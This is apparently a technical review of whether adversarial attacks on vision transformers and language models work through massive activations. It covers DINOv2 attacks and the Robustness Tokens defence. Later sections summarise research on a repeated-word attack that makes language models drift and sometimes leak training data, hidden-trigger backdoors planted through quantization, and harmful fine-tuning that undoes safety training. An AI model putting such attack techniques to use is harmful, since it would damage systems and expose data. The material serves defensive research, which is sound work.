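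In DINOv2 ViT-S and ViT-B, attacking the patch tokens does more damage than attacking the class token. On a standard set of photographs, attacking the class token left ViT-S with 7.9% accuracy and attacking the patch tokens left it with 0.1%. For ViT-B, the figures were 11.8% and 0.0%. The same difference in ViT-L, whose massive activations sit in patch tokens, would therefore not by itself support the hypothesis that attacks exploit those activations.

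### Where the damage starts

If an attack works through massive activations, it should do much of its damage in the layers where those activations form or in later ones. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tracked an attack's effects through the 12 layers of a ViT-B (numbered 0 to 11). They altered 500 images so that each one's final class token matched that of a randomly chosen target image.

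In layers 0 to 2, the class token of an altered image stayed very similar to that of the original. The two tokens became less similar in layers 3 to 8 and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11. Patch tokens showed the same pattern, and the effects appeared earlier in the feed-forward blocks than in the attention blocks.

Islam and colleagues then looked for neurons that mattered only when the image was altered. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, took the highest-scoring neurons for the altered image and removed any that also scored highly for the original. Multiplying the remaining neurons' activations by a small factor, such as 0.1, in layer 0 alone restored much of the model's accuracy. When they started at the last layer instead and extended the scaling to earlier layers, it had almost no effect until it reached layer 3.

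In vision transformers, massive activations usually appear later than that, around the middle of the network or after it. If the same timing holds in the model that Islam and colleagues used, the decisive changes begin before any massive activations appear. But every attack on an image starts by changing its pixels, so some early change is unavoidable. Massive activations could still contribute to the attack in later layers, but Islam and colleagues did not measure them.

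The experiment with damped neurons also needs caution, because changing layer 0 may simply disrupt a perturbation that was tuned to the unmodified network. On Imagenette, the treated ViT-B kept 72.3% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD but only 60.0% against a single-step attack. A single-step attack that outperforms an iterative one is a well-known warning sign of gradient masking, which Islam and colleagues mention as a possibility.

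### Does the damage pass through attention?

Massive activations affect the model largely by drawing attention to their tokens, so an attack that exploits them would probably change how attention is distributed. The gradient gives ordinary PGD little signal for making that change. An attention head's output depends on the attention weights and the value vectors, and the gradient has a part for each. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie et al., 2022) compared the two parts in several vision transformers, using a random natural image, and found that the part through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller.

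PGD works mostly through the values, while the attention weights stay almost fixed, because the gradient through softmax is tiny when one score is much higher than the rest. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995% of the weight, and raising the second score to 1 lowers this only to 99.988%. The effect is especially clear for a strong sink, which already draws nearly all the attention.

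This counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. The attack could shrink a massive activation through the feed-forward blocks, which don't use softmax, and that would then shift attention. Lovisotto and colleagues also didn't test DINOv2.

Attackers can avoid the small gradient by targeting the attention scores before softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues did this with adversarial patches, which replace a small square of the image with an arbitrary pattern instead of changing every pixel slightly. They optimised the pattern so that every token's query matched the key of the token at the patch's location. A patch covering 0.5% of the image could reduce a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy to 0%. In effect, the attacker creates a new attention sink, which is nearly the opposite of shrinking an existing one.

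Faint changes to the whole image can disrupt attention too. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) altered images so that the last layer's attention between patches overlapped as little as possible with the original. With changes capped at 2/255, this changed the classification of 83.5–86.4% of images in three vision transformers. Attacking the final features instead succeeded on 96.5–98.1%, and combining the two attacks raised this only slightly, to 97.4–98.4%. Attention is clearly a weak point, but an attacker can do more damage without targeting it. Silva and colleagues didn't measure massive activations either, so we can't tell from their results whether these were involved.

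### The missing experiment

No one appears to have repeated the one-image comparison on a larger set of images, or to have tested directly whether the drop in massive activations causes the errors. The closest thing to a causal test is in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, a November 2026 paper that doesn't cite the hypothesis. It reports that when the four largest activations in ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer, were zeroed before an attack, the share of predictions that the attack didn't change fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 38.75%.

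Zeroing these activations before the attack meant that fewer predictions survived. If the attack worked mainly by shrinking them, more should have survived. But zeroing also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered images from 71.88% to 59.38%, and a damaged model may be easier to fool for unrelated reasons.

Exchanging values between two runs of the same model would avoid most of this problem. Researchers could run an attacked image through DINOv2 ViT-L, reset only the massive activations to their values for the original image, and measure how much accuracy returns. They could also put the shrunken values from the attacked image into the run on the original image and measure how much accuracy is lost. If the attack works through massive activations, the first exchange should restore most of the lost accuracy and the second should cause a similar loss, while exchanging the same number of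 ordinary activations should do neither.

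## Does restoring normal values make a model more robust?

Robustness Tokens, a defence by Pulfer and colleagues, raises DINOv2's accuracy under attack from almost nothing to between 32% and 63%. With the defence, the largest activations returned to normal in the one DINOv2 image they examined. But the defence also works in models without massive activations, and they tested it only with attacks built for the undefended model. No one appears to have restored the massive activations alone and measured the effect.

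### How Robustness Tokens work

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which changes a model's weights, Pulfer and colleagues' method keeps the weights fixed and adds ten learned tokens to the input, alongside the class token and the patch tokens. Each added token is a vector of d numbers that is the same for every image. In the smallest DINOv2 model, where d is 384, the ten tokens contain 3,840 numbers, compared with the model's roughly 21 million weights.

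The added tokens influence the others through attention, since patches can attend to them and receive some of their value vectors. The added tokens can also attend to the patches, so their hidden states depend on the image from the first attention block onwards. Only the final hidden states of the class token and the patch tokens serve as features.

The ten tokens start as random numbers. Each training step then works as follows:

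1. Compute the features f(x) of eight clean images with the original model.
2. Attack these images with 30 steps of PGD, again using the original model, to get the altered images x_adv.
3. Run the clean and the altered images through the model with the tokens r added.
4. Adjust r so that both sets of features move closer to f(x).

The training objective has one term for clean images and one for attacked images:

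L_inv(r) = average of cos( f([r, x]), f(x) )

L_adv(r) = average of cos( f([r, x_adv]), f(x) )

Here [r, x] is the input with the tokens added. Training maximises the sum of the two terms, which is at most 2. The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged, and the second pulls the features of attacked images back to the clean ones. Neither term uses labels, so the same tokens can protect the model in any task.

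Training takes 200 steps and uses 1,600 images. Each step needs 30 gradient computations for the attack and one for the tokens, for a total of 6,200 over the whole run. Even a single token corrected much of the damage to the features, and using more than ten brought little or no further benefit.

### Results against the original attacks

The next table shows each DINOv2 model without and with the tokens. The feature similarity comes from an attack on features, like the attack used in training, and the PGD column comes from an attack on ImageNet labels. Segmentation scores measure overlap with the correct regions under an attack on segmentation.

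| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Segmentation, attacked | Feature similarity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.0% → 78.5% | 0.0% → 31.9% | 0.5% → 29.5% | 2.8 → 24.6 | 0.09 → 0.93 |
| ViT-B | 83.4% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 50.0% | 0.9% → 46.4% | 3.1 → 23.4 | 0.05 → 0.92 |
| ViT-L | 85.5% → 84.2% | 0.3% → 62.9% | 1.8% → 60.1% | 4.5 → 21.2 | 0.06 → 0.89 |
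| ViT-G | 85.2% → 85.6% | 0.3% → 63.1% | not reported | 4.7 → 23.3 | 0.12 → 0.89 |

Restoring normal values lowered accuracy on clean images by only half a point on average across these four models and the four versions with registers, while the segmentation score rose by 0.2. The adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy on average.

The tokens were trained only against the attack on features, but they also protect against label attacks and AutoAttack. They work in other model families too. They raised the similarity between attacked and clean features from −0.02 to 0.86 in OpenCLIP's base model, and from 0.16 to 0.74 in DeiT-III's.

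### Is restoration the cause?

Pulfer and colleagues repeated their one-image comparison with the tokens in place. The attack had shrunk the largest activations in both DINOv2 ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-L. The tokens brought them back to about their usual size in DINOv2, but seem to have pushed them above it in OpenCLIP. Yet the defence works at least as well in OpenCLIP, where it raises feature similarity under attack from 0.13 to 0.91. The defence therefore does not need to restore normal values to work.

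The OpenCLIP result does not rule out a weaker version of the idea, that a model might only need its massive activations to be large enough. Once a massive activation is much larger than everything else in its vector, normalisation makes its exact size unimportant. For example, RMSNorm turns both (1000, 1, 1, 1) and (2000, 1, 1, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 0, 0). On this view, an attack would do harm by shrinking the massive activations too far, and a repair that made them larger than normal would do no damage.

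The small models are a bigger problem for both versions. DINOv2 ViT-S has no massive activations and ViT-B has no high-norm tokens, but the defence raised their accuracy under PGD by 31.9 and 50 points, respectively. The tokens must protect these models in some other way, and the same mechanism may also account for much of the benefit in larger models. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works in small models without massive activations, but they don't discuss what this implies for their explanation.

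Restoration could also be a side effect of the training objective, which compares only final features. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the massive activations have disappeared by the final layer, so the objective doesn't directly train the model to restore them. They may return because normal features depend on them, as the hypothesis implies. Or the tokens may cancel the attack's effect in earlier layers, which would return all later activations, including the massive ones, to normal.

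These two possibilities differ in when an attacked image's activations should recover. Jiang and colleagues found that high norms appear at layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2 ViT-L. If the tokens mainly cancel the attack earlier, the image's ordinary activations should already be close to their clean values before layer 17. If the tokens mainly repair the massive activations, much of the recovery should come later. The published comparison can't distinguish the two because it shows only the largest activation in each layer.

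### Why larger models gain more

The hypothesis came from the observation that the defence helps larger models most. This trend is even more regular in the DINOv2 models with registers, where accuracy under PGD reaches 30.5%, 49.7%, 58.7% and 69.9% from the smallest model to the largest. But the features do not follow the same trend. In the models without registers, the defence brings attacked features slightly closer to the clean ones in ViT-S (0.93) than in ViT-G (0.89).

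One possible explanation is that larger models can classify correctly from imperfectly repaired features, not that their features are repaired better. This is tentative because the similarities and accuracies come from different attacks, and a cosine similarity averaged over many tokens can hide errors that affect classification.

A defence that changes only the input image shows a similar trend. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) protects DINOv2 with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels that it hasn't yet processed. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5 whether or not an attacker has raised it by 3.

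Belousov and colleagues tested dithering as a defence on image retrieval. They used a strong attack called SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. Without a defence, every model scored below 1.6 out of 100. With three-level dithering, ViT-S scored 72.0, ViT-B 82.8 and ViT-L 88.9. The ViT-L score was almost as high as on clean images. Belousov and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate dithering artefacts better. Dithering could also restore massive activations in ViT-L, but that can't explain the improvement from ViT-S to ViT-B.

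Larger models may also gain more from adversarial training in general. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy under adversarial training increased with model size for image models, including vision transformers of three sizes.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), text classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters were trained to resist short adversarial strings added to the end of a text. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Large and small models benefited in proportion, so larger models kept any initial lead but didn't extend it. Although smaller models needed more examples in that study, 1,600 images were probably enough for the small DINOv2 models,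 because the training curves level off within 200 steps at every size.

Another result from Howe and colleagues fits better. When they moved the adversarial string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept more of the robustness they had learned. Robustness Tokens similarly show a size trend in classification under label attacks, which differ from the attack used in training. They show no such trend in feature similarity under the kind of attack used in training. The segmentation scores don't fit this pattern, because they also come from a different attack but show no clear trend. Several plausible explanations for the size trend don't involve massive activations.

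### What if the attacker knows about the tokens?

The attacks used to test Robustness Tokens, including AutoAttack, all targeted the original model, as if the attacker didn't know the defence existed. AutoAttack normally runs against the defended model, so the 60.1% for ViT-L isn't comparable with the 62.12% of the best ImageNet model on the public leaderboard. Running AutoAttack on the original model also defeats the purpose of its gradient-free part, which is meant to test the defence directly.

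The effect of such an attack can be surprisingly fragile. In Belousov and colleagues' tests on DINOv2 ViT-S, PGD reduced accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 94.9% to zero. Mirroring the attacked images brought it back to 31.5%, and blurring them to 88.6%. Mirroring gives the model a different input from the one the attacker planned for, without repairing anything inside the model. Robustness Tokens might work partly in the same way, by changing the computation that the attacker tuned the image for.

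An attacker who has the tokens can easily mount an adaptive attack by adding them to the input, holding them fixed and running PGD through the whole defended model. If the tokens are secret, the attacker can train substitutes, which takes only 6,200 gradient computations. Training several sets and averaging the gradients over them, much as SIA averages over transformed images, might produce an attack that also works against the model with the real tokens. An attacker who can send the defended model many images could instead use a method that needs only its outputs.

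Pulfer and colleagues concede that an attacker "might be able to train such tokens" and use them to build a more effective attack. They reply that a defender can choose how many tokens to use, how to train them and in which layers to insert them. This variety helps less if different sets of tokens behave similarly. One could test this by training two sets, creating adversarial examples with one and measuring the model's accuracy on them with the other, but Pulfer and colleagues leave the question of what an attacker can infer to future research.

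No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on Robustness Tokens, but there is a worrying result for a close relative. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, also added learned tokens to a frozen vision transformer. They first trained the tokens, together with a classifier, on attacks that ignored the tokens. This is the feature of Robustness Tokens that matters most here, although Eskandar's tokens learned to predict labels rather than to match clean features. The table shows the results for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

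| Where the tokens go | Attacks used in training | Accuracy, no attack | PGD that ignores the tokens | PGD that uses the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | ignore the tokens | 93.2% | 87.6% | 1.2% |
| Every layer | ignore the tokens | 94.8% | 90.3% | 3.0% |
| Input only | use the tokens | 44.7% | not reported | 15.2% |
| Every layer | use the tokens | 79.1% | not reported | 38.3% |

In the two versions with tokens in every layer, training also adjusted the first step of the model, which turns patches into vectors.

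The defence in the first row gives almost no protection when the attack includes the tokens, though it looks excellent against an attack that ignores them. Keeping a defence secret might not help much either, since an attack that queries the defended model and needs no gradients left the defence in the second row with only 5.1% accuracy.

Training the tokens against adaptive attacks gives them some real robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and tokens placed only at the input do much worse. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that input tokens leave the vulnerable frozen network unchanged, while tokens in every layer change how it computes features. Robustness Tokens sit at the input, so their true robustness could be far below 63%. The training objectives and datasets differ, so only a direct test could show the size of the drop.

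Other defences that looked good have also lost most of their benefit once attackers knew about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), a study of defences for AI agents that view web pages, tested JPEG compression on 60 pages. Accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker did.

Later work on dithering from the Robustness Tokens group included informed attackers. Three-level dithering without blur kept 69.3% accuracy against an attacker who took the rounding into account, compared with 75.2% against one who didn't. A version with blur lost only 2.2 points, but the informed attack, as described, didn't account for the blur. An attacker could easily do so, since blurring has a simple gradient.

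Researchers have also continued to develop prompts, which are learned tokens added to the input, as a defence for models like CLIP. *MoAPT* (2025) trains a mixture of prompts. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) trains one robust prompt alongside decoy prompts meant to absorb misleading shortcuts in the data. Both methods aim to make the model's predictions robust, so neither requires the assumption that attacks exploit massive activations.

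### Restoring only the massive activations

A direct test would keep the massive activations at their normal values during an attack and leave the rest of the computation alone. A practical defence can't copy those values from a clean run, because the defender never sees the clean image. It could substitute average values instead, which barely changes accuracy when there is no attack.

In most vision transformers, the defender would have to work out which patch should hold the massive activations, and an attack may have changed that. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, they are always in the third register. Fixing all four registers at average values preserves the model's clean accuracy, and the remaining test is to do the same during an attack. Without this change, the model's accuracy under PGD is close to zero, so a substantial benefit would be easy to see.

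Jiang and colleagues built another suitable model while trying to remove high norms altogether. They switched off the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and gave each attention head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from those of a test-time register over 1,000 images. The added keys and values fully made up for the loss of the register neurons, and the high norms were gone from every layer.

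An attacker can't shrink massive activations in this model, because their contribution to attention is now the same for every image. If attacks work mainly by disturbing these activations, the modified model should be much harder to attack than the original, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

Either experiment would need two kinds of attack. Images attacked on the original model would show whether restoring the values undoes existing damage. The researchers would have to compare the result with that of an equally large but unrelated change to the network, because even mirroring an image can spoil such an attack. New attacks computed through the modified model would show whether it is more robust. If accuracy improved only on the old images, restoration would have disrupted the original attacks without removing the weakness.

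Restoring normal values would probably have limited benefit, because larger models are likely to share whatever weaknesses the attack exploits in small ones. It might still undo part of the damage in larger models, and even a small benefit against adaptive attacks would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis.

Changing activations during an attack is feasible. Islam and colleagues' defence damps certain neurons, and they needed only about 50 pairs of clean and attacked images to choose them. But they didn't choose neurons by activation size or restore normal values, so their results can't show what restoring massive activations would do.

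### Using large values to hide misleading text

Jiang and colleagues came closest to intervening directly on large values during an attack. They tested CLIP on photographs with misleading writing on them, and their method cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%. Text-recognition software first finds the largest area of writing, and the method then uses the register neurons to move the high norms onto the patches in that area. It changes only about 0.02% of the model's neurons.

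This defence works by hiding the writing rather than by restoring a normal value. Painting over the writing with the area's average colour worked just as well, but it covered about 10% of the image. The defence makes the activations less normal, because high norms usually form in uniform background and the defence puts them on patches with writing.

Masking also works only if the attack is confined to a known place. PGD spreads faint changes over the whole image, so masking the affected patches would hide the picture too. Even with written attacks, an attacker who knew about the defence could add a second, smaller word elsewhere, since the software masks only the largest area of text.

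## Can unusual inputs misuse the mechanism in language models?

Yes. When a text repeats one word hundreds or thousands of times, some language models develop massive activations at the repeated tokens, where there are normally none, and drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the neurons that produce massive activations at the first token. Holding one of those neurons at its ordinary value stopped the drift in the paper's examples. This is the clearest causal evidence so far that an input can do harm through massive activations.

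### How a repeated word passes for a first token

A model asked to repeat a word forever often complies for a while and then switches to something else. Pythia 12B, given the word "as" 50 times, went on to explain how 3D printing works. Nasr and colleagues described the problem in 2023 and found that it sometimes led ChatGPT to reveal text from its training data.

Yona and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, repeated tokens receive about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The norms of the repeated tokens' hidden states also grow with the number of repeats, until they are close to the norm of the beginning-of-text token. The model seems to treat the copies as first tokens.

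The mistake comes from how Llama 2 identifies a first token. In the heads of its first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so tokens tend to attend to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive hidden state, and a single neuron in the first feed-forward block is enough to separate first tokens from all later ones. The layer is in effect detecting a token that can attend only to itself. In a long run of identical tokens, nearly everything a token can attend to is a copy of itself, so its hidden state is almost the same as a first token's.

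Yona and colleagues also proved that the two cases become identical as the run gets longer. Take k ordinary tokens followed by n copies of one token whose value vector is v. If the ordinary tokens receive a total share p of the last copy's attention, the attention output is

(1 − p) · v + p · (weighted average of the ordinary tokens' value vectors)

Attention scores can differ only by a limited amount, so no token can receive more than e^δ/n of the weight, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. The share p is therefore at most k·e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the limit only v remains, which is what a token gets when it stands alone.

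Attention to an earlier token can fall slowly as another token is repeated. If the earlier token's score is 5 higher than each copy's, it has as much weight as 148 copies, since e⁵ is about 148. It still receives 13% of the attention after 1,000 repeats and 1.5% after 10,000.

The proof extends from one layer to the whole network. As the run grows longer, the model's prediction after it approaches the one it would make if the word were the entire text, so an earlier instruction to keep repeating the word loses its effect. The result covers any position encoding that acts only on queries and keys, including the rotary encoding in Llama and Mistral. It doesn't cover GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each token, so the copies of the word start out different.

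In practice, 500 repeats were enough to show the convergence in Llama 2. Yona and colleagues compared the first attention layer's output for a word on its own with its output for the same word repeated after a short introduction. The difference shrank for all four words they tried.

### Independent support

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the idea without long repetitions. They took ordinary text without a beginning-of-text token and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. The table gives the share of heads in which this token's average attention from itself and later tokens exceeds 30%:

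| Model | Normal attention | Forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The token also developed massive activations in all five models, though the effect was weaker in Mistral. Forcing self-attention in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect on attention, while forcing it in middle or late layers produced almost none. This fits the feed-forward amplifier's location in the early layers. Changing the position encoded in the first token's key hardly weakened its sink, so these models don't seem to rely on position to recognise the first token.

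Kiya and colleagues also used texts of 64 identical tokens. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position developed massive activations, but attention spread across the whole text because no token stood out. When they put one different word near the start, the tokens before it kept their massive activations and those after it mostly lost them.

The length of the run probably explains why this seems to conflict with Yona's result, in which the repeated words also follow other text. A single different word still receives a noticeable share of the attention after 60 copies of the repeated word, but much less after 1,000.

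The pattern in repeated texts was clear in the two Llama models and Qwen2, weaker in Mistral and barely detectable in Pythia 1B. Pythia 12B's digression about 3D printing may therefore have another cause, especially because it appeared after only 50 repeats.

### The neurons responsible and a repair

To find the neurons behind the large norms, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they add to the hidden state of the beginning-of-text token. They then set the top candidates to zero and checked whether the norms of the repeated tokens fell. They call the neurons that passed this test sink neurons. The table gives the number of repeats needed to trigger them, with layers counted from one:

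| Model | Repeats needed | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |

In the last three models, these are the two neurons that Oh and colleagues had ranked highest when looking for massive weights. Zeroing the sink neurons greatly reduced the norms of both the beginning-of-text token and the repeated tokens in all four models, so the same neurons cause the large values in both.

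Zeroing the massive activations would be a poor repair because the model depends on them at the first token. Yona and colleagues instead changed neuron 7890 in Llama 2 only at later tokens. While the model processes a prompt, their patch copies the neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally small, to every token after that. The patch uses the same value while the model generates its answer. The first token keeps its large values, but no later token can trigger the neuron.

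The patch stopped the drift in the two examples that Yona and colleagues published. They did not measure how often it works over a larger set of prompts, but they did test whether it harms the model in other tasks. The table shows the change in score on five standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
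| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, which suggests a small but real drop in performance. Llama 2 normally also has massive activations at the first full stop or newline. The patch presumably weakens those too. If so, the model doesn't need them for these tests.

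The model might drift because the repeated words crowd out the instruction, or because they develop massive activations. The patch helps to separate these causes. It leaves the first attention layer unchanged, so the crowding there remains, yet the drift stopped. Massive activations therefore seem to be the main cause at these lengths. A long enough run of repeated words could still crowd out the instruction, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their patch doesn't fully remove this weakness.

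### What the explanation leaves open

Some words, such as "dust", did not create attention sinks in Llama 2 however often they were repeated in the tests. These words may need longer runs, because the convergence proof applies to every token and almost any token develops massive activations in first position, but no one has tested this. The explanation of how the first attention layer recognises a first token is based only on Llama 2, and Yona and colleagues did not find the same behaviour in the other models.

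Researchers showed that some inputs without exact repetition trigger the same neurons as repeated words do, so a filter that blocks only repeated words would not remove the weakness.

Yona and colleagues explain why a model stops repeating. The biggest gap is that they don't explain why it sometimes goes on to reproduce memorised training text. Their example from Pythia 12B resembles a web page in the training data but rewords it, so it is weak evidence of memorisation.

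A model can drift without leaking memorised text. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test in which 3,750 prompts full of repeated tokens made the Gemini 2.5 models drift about 59% of the time, but only about 0.2% of the resulting text counted as memorised. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found that a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty comes before memorised text, though they think it is still not fully understood when models leak. Since most drifting produces no leak, massive activations can't be the whole cause of leaks, if they contribute at all.

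### The opposite of the image case

In the image that Pulfer and colleagues examined, the attack shrank massive activations where they should have been large. Repeated words instead create massive activations where there should be none. The first token keeps its large values, so attention still gets its usual constant from them, and the problem comes from the extra massive activations.

The repeated-word case therefore shows that an input can control massive activations and change a model's output through them. It doesn't show that shrinking them does damage, which the image hypothesis depends on. The repeated-word case is closer to Jiang's experiment with CLIP, in which moving high norms onto misleading writing hid the writing from the model. In both cases, tokens that should carry content acquire large values.

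Another difference is that a thousand copies of a word are easy to notice, while an adversarial image looks normal. But the repeated-word attack doesn't need gradients or access to the weights.

The repair is also easier in language models than in most vision transformers, because the defender knows in advance which token should have the large values and only has to keep those values low at later tokens.

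### Slowing down compressed models

Attackers can also exploit the extra computation that large activations require. The 8-bit method of Dettmers and colleagues uses 16-bit precision for any feature dimension that contains a value above 6. This adds little computation when there are few such dimensions, so an attacker can slow the model by creating more of them.

*QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) did this to vision transformers, using PGD to push at least one value in every dimension past the threshold. It added a second term to the loss to keep the model's answer the same, and capped pixel changes at 16/255, twice the cap in Pulfer's experiments. The attack raised ViT-B's memory use by 17.2%, computing time by 9% and energy use by 7%.

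One altered image can also slow down other people's requests. The method processes images in batches, and if one image has a large value in some dimension, the method uses 16-bit precision for that dimension across the whole batch. A single altered image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two and by 3.5% in a batch of 16.

These values are mostly outliers rather than massive activations. The attack targets a magnitude of 70, below the usual minimum of 100 for massive activations, and spreads large values over as many dimensions as possible. The paper's comparisons are still relevant to the image hypothesis. The table shows how each change to the images affected the number of outliers and how often the model kept its original answer, both relative to the original images. DeiT-B is another vision transformer of the same size.

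| Change to the image | ViT-B outliers | ViT-B answers kept | DeiT-B outliers | DeiT-B answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.99× | 48% | 1.02× | 68% |
| Ordinary PGD | 1.45× | 0% | 1.23× | 0% |
| QuantAttack | 16.8× | 90% | 5.3× | 89% |

Ordinary PGD changed every answer while increasing the number of outliers only moderately. QuantAttack added far more outliers but left about 90% of answers unchanged. So we can't reliably predict how much an attack harms accuracy from how much it disturbs large values. The comparison is limited because it counts outliers without measuring the size of the largest ones, and because QuantAttack is designed to preserve the model's answers. Without that protection, ViT-B kept only 26% of its answers and DeiT-B 20%.

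Normalisation limited where the attack could work. The attack created outliers only in the last three of ViT-B's 12 layers, mainly where the model had done further computation since the last normalisation step. Baras and colleagues also found that limiting high-precision multiplications removed most of the extra outliers without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, points out that such attacks can't push energy use above the network's maximum. Once every dimension is in 16-bit precision, the attacker can't raise energy use any further.

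Other attacks have slowed models down more. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also relies on repetition. Mixtral 8x7B sends each token to a few of several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, which may run on different devices. Repetitive prompts sent all tokens to the same experts, which made the model take about three times as long to respond. This attack doesn't depend on massive activations.

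More recent work on compressed models mostly concerns attackers who tamper with the model before anyone uses it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tests a defence against an attacker who trains vision models to produce very large activations in response to a hidden trigger. *ReQOR* (2026) examines an attack in which someone plants large weights in a language model, so that compression rounds nearby weights to zero and turns on a hidden behaviour.

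### Attention sinks as a defence

Attention sinks may also help protect a model during fine-tuning. When a company fine-tunes a model on customers' data, harmful examples in the data can undo the model's safety training. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting this risk by controlling how strongly each attention head uses the sink.

They first measure a head's average attention to the sink token on two sets of texts. Both contain the same kind of harmful requests, but one has harmful answers and the other has refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

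d_h = (attention to the sink with harmful answers) − (attention to the sink with refusals)

Fine-tuning then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty:

loss + λ · average over heads of max(d_h, 0)

A head that gives the sink 60% of its attention with harmful answers and 50% with refusals has a divergence of 0.1, so the penalty pushes the divergence down. A head with the opposite pattern has a divergence of −0.1 and incurs no penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength.

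Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 14B. They report improvements of 5.90%, 11.25% and 9.55% on three safety benchmarks, with about the same accuracy on the customer's task as earlier defences.

The evidence for why it works is weaker. In one experiment, the number of heads with positive divergence increased only from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to half. Liu and colleagues also switched off heads to test whether those with positive divergence cause harmful answers, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. According to its summary and a figure caption, switching them off made the model less harmful, but according to one passage it did the opposite.

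The penalty acts on attention, and Liu and colleagues did not measure massive activations. Attention sinks and massive activations are closely linked in Llama 3 8B, where Li found that removing the largest activations nearly eliminated the sink. But many heads can change how much they use a sink while the massive activations behind it stay the same, so the success of this defence doesn't show that massive activations have a role in safety.

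## Do massive activations protect a network against attack?

They may, but the evidence so far comes mostly from small networks and weak attacks. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues argue that massive activations make a network harder to attack by moving data points away from where the network switches from one simple rule to another. Pulfer and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that attacks exploit massive activations. Fahradyan's team found that large values and resistance to attack develop together during training, but it is less clear that the large values cause the resistance, or that they are massive activations in the original sense.

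### Linear regions and local complexity

The argument treats a network as a function made of flat pieces. ReLU, a common activation function, returns max(0, t), so a neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that rises in a straight line. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x − 3)

The function is flat below 1, rises with slope 1 between 1 and 3, and falls with slope −1 above 3. The neurons switch at 1 and 3, and these two boundaries divide the inputs into three linear regions. A larger network has far more boundaries, but within any one region it still computes Ax + c, with a fixed matrix A and vector c. Smooth activation functions such as GELU have no exact switching point, so this description is only approximate for networks that use them.

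Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, introduced a count of the boundaries near a data point, called local complexity. They compute it in four steps:

1. Choose P random perpendicular directions and move a distance r both ways along each, which gives 2P test points around the data point.
2. Pass the test points through the network.
3. In each layer, count the neurons that are on for some test points and off for others.
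4. Add up the counts from all layers.

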